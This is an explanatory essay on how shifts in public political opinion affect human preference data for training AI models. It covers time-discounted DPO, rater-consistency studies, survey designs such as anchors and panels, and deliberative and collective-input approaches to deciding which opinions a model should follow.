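The scores r_A,t and r_B,t can now differ from one date to another, even though the answers stay the same. The developer wants the scores for the present, T, but has judgments only from earlier dates. The method therefore fits the present scores to all the data and makes older pairs count for less. Training minimises this total:

Loss = Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × (−ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer))

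The part in the last brackets is ordinary DPO. It is large when the model scores the answer the rater rejected higher than the one the rater chose. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of how much more likely training has made that answer. The new part is the weight γ^(T − t − 1), where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, the newest pairs have a weight of 1, pairs about 14 time steps older count half as much, and pairs 50 steps older count about 8% as much. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

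The discount also reduces how much information the data provides. If a dataset has the same number of pairs in each of 100 time steps, a γ of 0.95 leaves about as much information as 39 steps at full weight. This loss is worthwhile only if the older pairs are misleading.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 2, using datasets with 100 time steps. They measured how often the trained model ranked new pairs of answers in the same order as the latest labels.

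| Simulated change | Result of non-stationary DPO |
| --- | --- |
| Opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Above 60% correct, compared with about 55% for standard DPO |
| Labels switched from one reward model to another at step 51, 66 or 81 | Up to about 20 points better than standard methods |
| Labels moved gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | More than 10 points better than standard DPO |
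| No change | About the same as standard DPO |

These gains are substantial, but they came from tests with drastic changes in preferences. In the test that switched between reward models, when the switch reversed 70% of the labels or fewer, non-stationary DPO only matched standard DPO. An election would probably reverse far fewer. Adding the date to each prompt and training with standard DPO barely helped.

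A more serious limitation for political data is that every simulated change lasted. The new preferences still held when the researchers tested the model, as if opinion on immigration had stayed at 55%. They never tested a case in which preferences went back to where they started. The paper's stated aim is to match present preferences. For a developer who wants to know what people will think next year, that is enough only if opinion doesn't change.

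The developer also has to choose γ. In the tests that moved from helpfulness to safety, the researchers calculated it from the known date of the change. Their formula gives about 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. Their mathematical guarantee also assumes a known limit on how far preferences can drift. For immigration, nobody in 2024 could have known the date of the change or the limit on drift.

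### Later methods and real changes in taste

*Controllable AI* (2026) cites discounting old data as a remedy for drifting preferences, and notes that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't repair an outdated reward model. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of ways to keep updating language models, describes a training objective with one term that fits current preferences and a second that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The second term would soften the effect of a passing mood but also slow the response to a lasting change, so the developer has to decide how strong to make it.

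Other methods update their estimates as feedback comes in. *PREFER* (2026) learns which aspects of a product a reader wants a review summary to cover. Its test also used a constructed change, a gradual shift in preference from one aspect to another, and the method's estimates lagged behind. That lag is a flaw when a change lasts, but it could be an advantage when the change is about to reverse.

Some recent work does use real histories, though of personal tastes rather than politics. *WASP* (2026) found that a person's most recent writing was slightly more useful for predicting their text than their older writing. In one of its two datasets, the prediction error was 2.451 with the most recent text, 2.497 with the oldest and 2.539 with text by someone else, so even a person's oldest text was more useful than a stranger's.

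*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 sustained interests in records of what people engaged with online. About 8% were emerging and 13% were fading. A system that adapts to its users has to detect new interests from little evidence without reacting to noise, and drop interests that have ended. Someone planning a cruise may ask about little else for a month and then never mention it again, so a system that discounted older data would be most wrong just after the trip.

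### Changed values and unsteady answers

People sometimes answer inconsistently, so some differences between old and new judgments reflect neither a lasting change nor a shared mood. *Moral Change or Noise?* examined this inconsistency in a study where participants answered the same questions repeatedly. They chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney when only one was available. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

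The researchers invited people to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. To stop people from recognising these, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and which patient was on the left. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. The results cover only those 404, who may have been more conscientious than most.

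For each repeated comparison, the researchers worked out which patient a person usually chose and how often they chose the other one. On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were split evenly between the two patients. People who weighed more features or took longer to decide were also less consistent.

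The researchers conclude that the instability is not just random noise, because it depends on how people make their decisions. The link with difficulty is weak support for this, because under the Bradley-Terry formula even someone whose preferences never change will be inconsistent on close calls.

A second measure comes closer to detecting real change. For each person, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the choices from each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices on 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated:

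Model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their agreement corrected for chance is 0.6. Sessions further apart in time should differ more if people's values are changing, but not if people are only answering inconsistently. They did differ more, but the correlation between agreement and time apart was only −0.12, so most of the disagreement had little to do with the time between sessions.

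The researchers then split participants at the median on each measure:

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models fitted to each session | People | What happened over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They relied more on the features that mattered most to them |
| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | They did the same, but started by weighing more features |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | They kept weighing many features in much the same way |
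| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | They kept weighing many features but changed how much each one counted |

Each pattern has more than one explanation. People who came to rely on fewer features may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should prefer their early choices. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, which would make their later choices better. People who kept weighing many features may not have settled views yet, or they may think that each case deserves its own careful judgment. The researchers conclude that choices alone, even from several sessions, can't show why a particular person changed. They recommend asking people for their reasons.

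Instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, although that model made more errors in every group. Some of this error is unavoidable, since no model can correctly predict both answers when someone answers the same question differently each time.

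The timing of the errors is better evidence of real change. For the people who were unsteady on both measures, a network trained on one session made more errors the further it got into later sessions. This pattern was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the fourth. Fatigue could cause the same pattern, though, and the study lasted at most about two weeks, which is too short to show how judgments change over an election cycle.

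*Moral Change or Noise?* describes discounting methods such as non-stationary DPO as appropriate for legitimate changes, meaning those that come from adopting new values or thinking further. Methods designed for noisy labels could handle random inconsistency. But developers can't use any of these methods to determine which kind of change is in the data.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports even less consistency in a small test with AI answers. Ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. These figures are rough because only ten people took part, but they suggest that ordinary inconsistency is greatest in close calls, where a political mood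 should also matter most.

### Evidence that can help

Developers need dated, repeated judgments of the same items to tell a lasting change in preferences from a passing shift. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or timing information needed for this. Without dates, developers can't even give judgments less weight based on when they were made.

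Repeating items helps distinguish inconsistent answers from a shared shift. Suppose 100 raters compare A and B before a campaign and again during it. At first, 50 prefer A. In the second round, 32 of the 100 change their answers. If 16 switch in each direction, support for A stays at 50%, and the switching is probably noise. If 22 switch to A and 10 switch to B, support for A rises to 62%, because most of the switches were in the same direction. A third round after the campaign could show whether those raters switched back.

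A panel can also rule out a change in who is answering. Chen and colleagues compared Chatbot Arena votes cast at least a month apart by the same voter on the same two unchanged models, and the share of "both are bad" votes still rose by 2.3 percentage points a month. Voters were no harsher right after a comparison that included a strong model, so the rise wasn't a momentary reaction to seeing a better model. New voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. These results point to a lasting rise in standards, at least over the 15 months studied.

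Chen and colleagues looked for jumps in the preference votes when the website's design changed and on 36 dates when nothing had happened. The jumps averaged 1.6 points in both cases, so the redesigns probably weren't responsible. A developer could compare an election with ordinary weeks in the same way. A larger jump around the election would show that it mattered, but only later data could show whether its effect lasted.

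Even after measuring a drift well, a developer still has to decide what to do about it. Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from comparisons that didn't involve a given model, then subtracted it from that model's own results. This cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. But they warn against removing all drift, because users' needs may really have grown.

Developers can also ask people directly whether they have changed their minds. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested whether AI models could tell from long simulated conversations that a user's preference had changed. The models often failed, even when given every relevant conversation. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points in one case and 11 in another. Raters could also state when their preferences have changed, though they may not know why. Cohen's students, for example, didn't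 notice how much they were following their party.

The time raters take to choose may also be informative. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't adapt to an unfamiliar person's preferences from their either-or choices alone, even with unlimited data, but can if it also has their response times. The result is theoretical and concerns new preferences in general, and response times wouldn't show whether those preferences will last.

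The speed of a change doesn't reliably show whether it will last. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a society's values change over years, decades or even centuries, which suggests that a swing within months is usually not a change in values. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates sudden shocks to values as well as gradual drift, because a crisis or a new technology can quickly make old values obsolete. The Danish voters who followed their parties on welfare cuts also changed their opinions within two months, and that change seems to have lasted.

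The type of issue is probably more useful. On equality issues, American opinion has moved in one direction for decades, so discounting old judgments makes sense. On issues that divide the parties, opinion tends to turn against whoever governs, so a developer should expect some of a recent swing to reverse after a change of government. In June 2024, this was a reason to doubt that the 55% would last if Trump won, but the election was still five months away.

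## Collecting preferences so that the date matters less

Even if a developer can't tell whether a swing in raters' judgments will last, they can collect data so that no single month has much influence. Election researchers have measured opinion during campaigns for decades, and most of their methods would also work for preference data. No single method is enough, because the news can change what people ask, who does the rating and how raters judge.

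### Spreading collection over time

Surveys take weeks to complete, so respondents answer on different dates. Bartels, in *Three Virtues of Panel Data for the Analysis of Campaign Effects*, describes a method that makes use of this, called the rolling cross-section. Researchers arrange the interviews so that each day's respondents are a comparable random sample, then treat the date as a possible cause of differences between days.

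The National Annenberg Election Survey of 2008 shows how much work this takes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 57,967 American adults by telephone between December 2007 and the day before the election. It added a batch of random phone numbers every day and called each number up to 18 times over 14 days. After the first two weeks, a typical day's interviews mixed people who answered the first call with people who took many calls to reach. If the center had started calling all the numbers at once, the early interviews would have come mostly from people who are easy to reach.

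Even so, only about 19% to 23% of households took part, so the daily samples could be similar to one another and still not represent the country. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, add that some people will answer only before an event and others only after it. A rolling design reduces the resulting difference between the two groups but probably won't eliminate it.

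To copy the design, a vendor would invite a random part of its pool each week and give those raters prompts drawn at random from a single bank. Bertoli and colleagues advise researchers running online volunteer surveys not to group invitations by type of person, to send the batches in random order, and to enforce any quotas within each batch. The same advice applies here. If a quota covers the whole project, the groups that are easiest to recruit may fill their places in the first week, and the last week's raters will then be quite different from the first week's.

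Spreading collection over more dates reduces date-related error, which adding raters can't do. But a year of collection usually falls within one presidency, so it can't average out the public's reaction to the party in power. Spreading collection out also conflicts with developers' preference for judgments of their current model's answers. A developer who spread one order over a year would pay for many judgments of answers from a model it had already replaced. Lambert warns in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that data that doesn't fit directly into the training process often goes stale.

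A reasonable compromise would be to buy most of the data in short bursts and collect a small number of judgments every week in between. *High Frequency Polling* makes a similar case for cheap daily polls of volunteers, which can track changes in opinion even though the volunteers don't represent the public.

### Rating the same pairs in every window

The weekly judgments are most useful if some of them are about anchor items, a fixed set of prompts and answers that raters judge in every collection window. Because the anchors never change, a shift in votes on them must come from the raters, the instructions or chance.

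In this invented example, each anchor is a pair of answers about immigration, like A and B, where one starts with the economy and the other with the border. In each window, raters judge the anchors and new pairs of the same kind.

| Window | Anchors: chose the border-first answer | Period effect | New pairs: chose the border-first answer | New pairs, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring | 50% | −4 | 48% | 52% |
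| October, before an election | 59% | +5 | 62% | 57% |
| Following spring | 53% | −1 | 55% | 56% |

The anchors average 54% over the three windows, and each window's period effect is how far its anchor result falls above or below that average. The developer subtracts this effect from the same window's result for the new pairs. Support for border-first answers seemed to rise by 14 points between spring and October, but the correction reduces the rise to five points. The remaining rise could reflect better border-first answers from a newer model, or chance.

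Subtracting the period effect in percentage points works well enough for pairs near 50%. For lopsided pairs, the developer should subtract it on the log-odds scale that the Bradley-Terry formula uses, because an effect that moves a pair from 50% to 55% would move a 90% pair only to about 91.7%.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the number of anchor votes. With 400 independent votes in a window, the anchor result has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a small period effect would be indistinguishable from noise, and subtracting it could make the data worse. With 2,500 votes, the standard error is one point. Collecting anchor votes adds to the cost of the dataset, because judgments of an old model's answers do little to train a new one.

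Anchors also become politically outdated. An answer that recommends tightening the asylum rules means something different once a government has tightened them. The developer can replace a few anchors at a time, keeping enough old ones to link each window to the previous one. Anchors about immigration may also be no help in measuring how raters judge answers on election fraud, where opinion can move in the opposite direction.

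The correction treats the average of the windows as normal. If support stays at 59% for years, the 54% is out of date, and the developer has subtracted a real change in opinion.

### Bringing back the same raters

Anchor results can shift because the team has changed or because its members have changed how they judge. A panel of returning raters helps to distinguish these causes.

Panels also show how much apparent change is noise. Bartels analysed a panel of Americans who gave their opinions of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan in early 1980, in June and in September. A simple analysis suggested that only about 21% of people's opinions carried over from the first interview to the last, but the figure was 63% after Bartels allowed for random error in the answers. A developer who compared raters' choices in spring and October without allowing for such error could badly overestimate the effect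 of the campaign.

Keeping a panel together is hard. The 1980 study retained 75% of its members through three rounds, and Bartels says about 90% is typical for two interviews six weeks apart. After the 2008 election, the Annenberg researchers reached 53% of the people they tried to interview again. In their online survey, 10,472 of 28,985 respondents took part in all five rounds, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *2008 NAES Telephone and Online Data Sets*. If supporters of the losing party are more likely to leave, the panel's politics will change. But the developer still has the earlier choices of those who left and can check whether they differed from everyone else's.

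Answering repeated surveys can change the people who stay in a panel. Bertoli and colleagues warn that respondents may repeat their earlier answers, rush through familiar questions, or form a firm opinion because the first survey made them think about the subject. Bartels compared panel members with fresh respondents and found little difference in how they judged candidates or chose whom to vote for, but clear differences in turnout and interest in the campaign. Raters get far more practice than survey respondents do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists how repetitive labelling affects people's own preferences as an open question.

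Bertoli and colleagues propose a way to survey the same people twice without repeating questions. To apply it to preference data, the developer would split the anchors into two similar sets. Half the raters, chosen at random, would judge set 1 before the election and set 2 after it, and the other half would do the reverse. Comparable people would then have judged each set at both times, and no rater could repeat an earlier answer. The developer would need to know the date of the event in advance, which is easy for most elections but impossible for a terrorist attack.

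Their simulations show when the split design is worth the extra trouble. The true effect was five points on a 100-point scale, and a fifth of the ordinary panel repeated their first answer, which lowered the panel's estimate to about four points. With 1,000 people, the ordinary panel was still more reliable, because comparing people with themselves removes a lot of random variation. With about 3,500 or more, the split design was more reliable. When fewer than 10% repeated their first answer, the ordinary panel was more reliable even with 10,000 people. Few raters will remember a pair of answers after six months, so an ordinary panel is probably the better choice for most developers.

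The best design combines new raters with returning ones. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *About NAES08-Online* describes a panel in which every round was also a rolling cross-section, with invitations sent out daily. Researchers could use it to follow individuals, compare dates and test whether long-standing members answered differently from newer ones. This design doesn't remove the effect of a shared mood from the data, but it makes that effect much easier to detect.

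### Weighting by party or past vote

If the team's political makeup has changed, the developer can weight raters' votes to match the earlier makeup. In the earlier example, support for answer A fell from 48.8% to 46.8% when Democrats dropped from 47% to 42% of the team. Weighting Democrats' votes to count as 47% of the total again brings support back to 48.8%.

If a news event also makes everyone five points less likely to choose A, the raw figure falls to 41.8%. Weighting raises it to 43.8% but doesn't remove the five-point drop, because the weights change how much each group counts, not what its members chose.

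The Xbox sample that Gelman and colleagues studied likewise showed a small drop in Obama's support after the first debate of 2012, even when weighted by party and past vote. The drop was concentrated among independents, moderates and people who hadn't voted in 2008, and most of the supporters Romney gained had been undecided. One would expect real changes of mind in these groups, so removing this shift too would have overcorrected the data.

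The developer should weight raters by the party they reported when they joined, as Gelman and colleagues did. If an event changes people's judgments and their party at the same time, weighting by current party mixes up the two changes.

Weighting by age, sex and race isn't enough on its own, as the Xbox data showed, yet public preference data rarely includes even detailed demographics. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tests whether training on a more representative group of raters changes a model's behaviour. It used PRISM partly because few other datasets would have allowed the experiment.

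Asking raters about their politics is easy, although some may not want to tell an employer how they vote. Choosing a target population when weighting their ratings is harder, because a model with users in 50 countries has no obvious electorate to match.

### Putting the date into the reward model

A developer can also estimate the period effect while training the reward model. Adding the same amount to every score in October would achieve nothing, because it would cancel out when the model compares two answers. The period term has to apply to some feature that one answer has and the other lacks:

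P(B preferred to A in window w) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_B − r_A + u_w(z_B − z_A))))

Here z is 1 for an answer that starts with the border and 0 otherwise, and u_w is the extra appeal of border-first answers in window w. The developer requires the u_w terms to average zero across the windows. In use, the developer sets u to zero, so the model scores answers as raters would in an average window.

In the anchor results from the table, the log-odds of choosing the border-first answer are 0 in spring, 0.36 in October and 0.12 the following spring. Their average, 0.16, becomes the lasting gap between the scores, and the period terms are −0.16, +0.20 and −0.04. A reward model trained only on the October votes would learn a gap of 0.36. Suppose the language model starts out giving both answers equally often, and the penalty weight β is 0.1. In the ideal case, training on the October gap would make it give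 the border-first answer 97% of the time. The corrected gap would make that 83%, which is still a strong lean but reflects raters' average preference over the three periods.

The period term also stops the window with the most votes from dominating. If 80% of the votes came from October, an ordinary reward model would learn something close to raters' October preferences, even with data from all three windows.

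The method fails when the topics raters judge change with the date. Suppose raters judged immigration answers only in October and bicycle answers only in spring. The October gap of 0.36 could then come entirely from a lasting preference, entirely from a period effect, or from any mixture of the two. All of these explanations fit the votes equally well, and more votes from the same two periods wouldn't help. A new model version or new instructions that arrive just as the campaign starts cause the same problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend looking for sudden changes in the labels around such operational events. Having some raters keep using the old instructions for a few weeks after the new ones are introduced would be better still.

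Developers also have to keep the number of period terms small. Bartels calculates that a fairly simple model of a 60-day campaign, with five fixed voter characteristics and five attitudes, would need 3,000 estimates if every effect could change daily. Bartels suggests grouping days into weeks, or assuming no effect on days without important events. For preference data, developers could sensibly start with a few features and one term per window.

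Nobody seems to have published a test of such a period term on political preference data. In the nearest result, from experiments on non-stationary DPO, adding the date to each prompt barely improved standard DPO, though the goal there was to match the latest preferences rather than an average.

### What a dataset should record

Outsiders can't apply any of these corrections unless the developer publishes the necessary information. For each judgment, a dataset should give:

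- the date of the judgment, and the date someone wrote the prompt if that was different
- a code that identifies the rater without naming them
- when and how the rater was recruited, and their party or past vote at that time
- the version of the instructions and of the models that wrote the answers
- whether the pair is an anchor

The documentation should also list major events during collection and any changes to recruitment. Bertoli and colleagues recommend keeping daily logs of invitations, which would show whether some groups were missing on particular dates. Exact times combined with a rater's politics might identify that person, so a developer could publish the week instead, which is precise enough for most of these methods.

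Researchers disagree about how common such records are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that preference data often includes timestamps but less reliably includes rater codes. Ghafouri and colleagues are less optimistic about the most widely used datasets. Both views can be right, since a timestamp is of limited use if nobody judges the same thing twice.

Recent open datasets tend to document who the raters were and how they judged better than when they judged. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, introduced Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They balanced part of it by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by party. The main features they list include overlapping raters, many conversations per rater and written reasons for choices, but not dates or repeat judgments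 over time. The dataset may still contain timestamps that the paper doesn't highlight. MultiPref, an older dataset that researchers still use, includes what *ResponseRank* (2025) calls extensive metadata, such as the strength of each preference and the time a rater spent on it, but the time spent doesn't show whether a judgment came before or after an election.

### Concentrating on contested items

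Using these methods on most preference data would waste money, because most rating has nothing to do with politics. Only about 2% of the preference data for OLMo 2 was political, and an election is unlikely to change which answer about a bicycle repair is better. This is mainly a reason to use the methods selectively. If every judgment costs the same, using 5% of the judgments in a $500,000 contract as anchors would cost $25,000. Ghafouri and colleagues respond similarly to complaints about the cost of consistency checks, arguing that a small set of repeated items can already be informative, though nobody yet knows the minimum that would improve the data.

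Choosing contested items by topic would miss some of them. Zhang and colleagues showed 15,000 people in the same five countries answers to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. Within each country, people differed widely in whether they preferred answers with more secular or more traditional values. For example, they might disagree about whether a reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" should mention faith. A developer should therefore look for pairs of answers that split raters, especially by party, and include a few uncontested pairs for comparison.

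Many current datasets may contain few pairs of answers that express different values, because models tend to write similar answers. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When they asked a model for four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset. The approach should help models learn from people who disagree, but it also gives raters more choices that a political mood could affect, so developers who adopt it have more reason to record the date of each rating.

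Community Alignment could also supply some of the anchors. It includes 2,582 sets of answers that were each judged by at least ten people. A developer could pick the sets that divided raters most and have new raters judge them before and after the next election, with enough raters on each set to measure a shift.

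## Which opinion an AI model should follow

A developer who corrects preference data for its date treats a passing opinion as an error. In the anchor example, the developer subtracted five points of support that raters sincerely gave to border-first answers in October. Whether that was right depends on how much weight a developer should give to public opinion at a particular moment. Statistical tests can't answer that question, and democratic theorists have long argued about a similar one.

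### The case for counting a passing opinion

The public can turn against immigration under one government and relax under the next while wanting the same amount throughout. Each government can then learn from the polls whether it has gone too far, but averaging the polls over several years would hide this. A politician who saw only the average of Gallup's polls from 2021 to 2024 would have missed that, by June 2024, most Americans wanted less immigration.

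People may also think hardest during heated periods. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that most people have little reason to study public issues, because one opinion among millions is unlikely to change anything. But they add that a great national debate occasionally gets the public to weigh an issue seriously, and suggest the civil rights movement as an example. A developer who automatically discounted data from unusual months would also discount the opinions people formed during such debates.

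Filtering also gives developers power. Nobody can tell during a swing whether it will last, so a developer who removes it has decided, with little evidence, to give the public's current opinions less weight than last year's. People who work at AI companies have political views too, and could easily see a swing they dislike as temporary and one they like as progress. Applying the same rule to every collection window limits that discretion, but someone at the company still has to choose the rule.

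These arguments are stronger for governments than for AI models. A government can hear a complaint, act on it, and learn whether it did enough. A model trained on October's labels may reach users the following spring and still be in use a year later, perhaps under a different government. By then, a rater's judgment of "too permissive" could refer to rules that no longer exist. The public mood in October is most relevant when a user asks about it, and a dated poll would answer that question better than a bias in the model's other answers.

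### The case for considered judgment

People may reject an opinion they formed in a politically heated month once they have heard the other side. One view is therefore that a model should follow what the public would think after informed discussion. The Deliberative Poll, a method associated with the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin, is designed to measure this.

A random sample of the public first answers a questionnaire. Participants then receive briefing materials, which an advisory committee whose members hold differing views has checked for balance. They discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question panels of competing experts, and then answer the same questionnaire again. They don't have to agree, and their answers are confidential, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group.

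Fishkin and his co-authors ran a large deliberative poll, called America in One Room, in a Dallas hotel from 19 to 22 September 2019. There, 523 registered voters discussed 47 policy proposals, while a control group of 844 answered the same questionnaires without attending. Democrats and Republicans were sharply split on 26 of the proposals. After the weekend, the two parties' average positions were significantly closer on 20 of those. The table gives average support for four of the 26, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

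| Proposal | Republicans, before → after | Democrats, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 7.9 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |

On the three immigration proposals, both parties moved in the same direction, and Republicans moved further. The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. The control group hardly changed. The Green New Deal was an exception, with the parties ending up slightly further apart.

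A developer couldn't get the same result by attaching a briefing sheet to each rating task. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier Deliberative Polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all, perhaps because balanced arguments influence readers in opposite directions. They also cite research suggesting that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgments. Developers could easily apply this by asking raters for written reasons, though nobody seems to have tested whether doing so makes political ratings less sensitive to the news.

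The effects on opinion didn't last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the 26 divisive questions into one score and measured it again in July 2020, ten months after the event. Participants had moved considerably back toward their original positions, and the remaining change seemed no larger than the control group's. According to PolicyEd, their feelings toward the other party had mostly reverted too.

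Their voting intentions did differ, however. In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and his co-authors attribute the difference to greater political engagement. Participants followed the campaign more closely, for example, and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress.

They argue that reversion doesn't undermine a Deliberative Poll as a way of consulting the public. Memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and media, but the poll still recorded what a cross-section of voters thought while the arguments were fresh. A government can treat that as a recommendation.

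This defence is reasonable, but it means that a considered opinion can also be a passing one. In Gallup's polls, Republicans' 40-point swing on immigration lasted into 2026, although nobody had briefed the respondents or had them discuss the issue with opponents. In Dallas, where people discussed the issues carefully, their views as a whole had largely returned to where they started within ten months. A developer may therefore have to choose between keeping only lasting opinions, which would mean discarding the Dallas results, and following considered ones, which would mean preferring the Dallas results to Gallup's.

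Organisers can also influence what people conclude after discussion by choosing which issues they discuss. Fishkin and his co-authors point out that participants moved right on economic issues and left on the other four areas, and that deliberation can move people either way depending on the issues selected. This answers the charge that deliberation always favours the left. But a 28-point lead for one candidate would still make many Republicans suspicious of the process, even though more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group.

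Theorists known as realists doubt that the public has a considered will. Fishkin and colleagues count Joseph Schumpeter, Richard Posner, Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels among them. Posner called reliance on the public's thoughtful judgment a "pipe dream hardly worth the attention of a serious person". Realists think that what people say they want is largely a product of manipulation or party loyalty, and that the point of democracy is to transfer power peacefully while protecting rights.

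If the realists are right, ratings from a quiet May record the effects of earlier campaigns, so correcting October's data to match May's wouldn't make it more authentic. Realism gives no reason to prefer October's ratings either. A realist would probably care more about whether the public can remove the people who make the decisions. Voters can dismiss a government, but people who dislike how a company has trained its chatbot can usually only switch to another one.

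### Asking the public how AI should behave

Several organisations have asked people directly how AI should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a consultation on the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Meta released the Community Alignment dataset, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers a series of international surveys.

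| Exercise | Date | Participants | What they did | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them | No known repeat |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Results in August 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked four answers to each prompt and gave reasons | OpenAI says it is still investing in the approach |
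| Community Alignment | First released in 2025 | 3,603 raters in five countries | Picked the best of four answers | Grew from almost 200,000 comparisons to 233,319 |
| Global Dialogues | Every other month | More than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds | Answered topical questions and gave reasons | An eighth round in 2026 |

Collective Constitutional AI had the most direct effect on a model, though only in an experiment. Participants cast 38,252 votes on an online platform called Polis. The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive statements, which left 275, and the software sorted voters into two groups with similar opinions. Each statement then got a score for agreement across the groups:

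Group-aware consensus = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree)

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to get into the "Public" constitution. If 95% of one group and 30% of the other agreed with a statement, it would score only 0.29 and fail. It would fail even if the first group made up 65% of voters, which would put overall support at 72%. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* says the process involves a kind of majority rule, but that isn't quite accurate, because either large group can block a statement, though people whose views don't form a group of their own cannot.

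Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's principles, and the other used principles Anthropic had written for Claude. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Its answers to opinion questions matched every political group's views slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

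Principles chosen this way probably depend less on the political calendar than ordinary ratings do, because the formula removes most of what divides people. But it also leaves the contested questions open. One of the public's principles is to choose the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible", but this doesn't settle whether a model should begin an answer about immigration with the economy or the border. Everyone can read the principle, though. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a written constitution is easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. Changes to a constitution are also easier to see.

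For its consultation, OpenAI chose prompts for which the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. Participants ranked the answers to each prompt, and an AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

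OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, it decided to make some of the changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't measure how the changes affected a trained model or ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

OpenAI acknowledges that its methods don't capture how principles shift over time, and that participants need more context and more time to deliberate. It reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people in an earlier announcement about the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it says it continues to invest in collective alignment, but it hasn't committed to repeating the same questions at regular intervals.

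Zhang and colleagues at Meta instead aimed to help models serve people who disagree. They found that answers from 21 leading models matched only 41% of people's preferences on two broad dimensions of values. They then tried to train models to express particular values. Models trained on ordinary sets of candidate answers did little better than the originals, but those trained on deliberately varied answers won around 70% to 90% of comparisons. These were research models, and the release of Community Alignment, a resource for other developers, didn't itself change a product.

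A model that adapts to each user doesn't need to choose one public's opinion to follow, and it can stay current if it keeps learning. But it would follow a user's mood during a heated month even more closely than a model trained on last year's ratings would. It would also need default behaviour for people who haven't revealed their views.

Global Dialogues comes closest to regular measurement, but its subjects vary. Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, reports that nearly one in five people consider a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable. The eighth round, described in the project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, asked how to share the wealth that AI creates. Researchers can track changes only on the questions that the organisers repeat. The surveys inform developers and policymakers but don't train a model by themselves.

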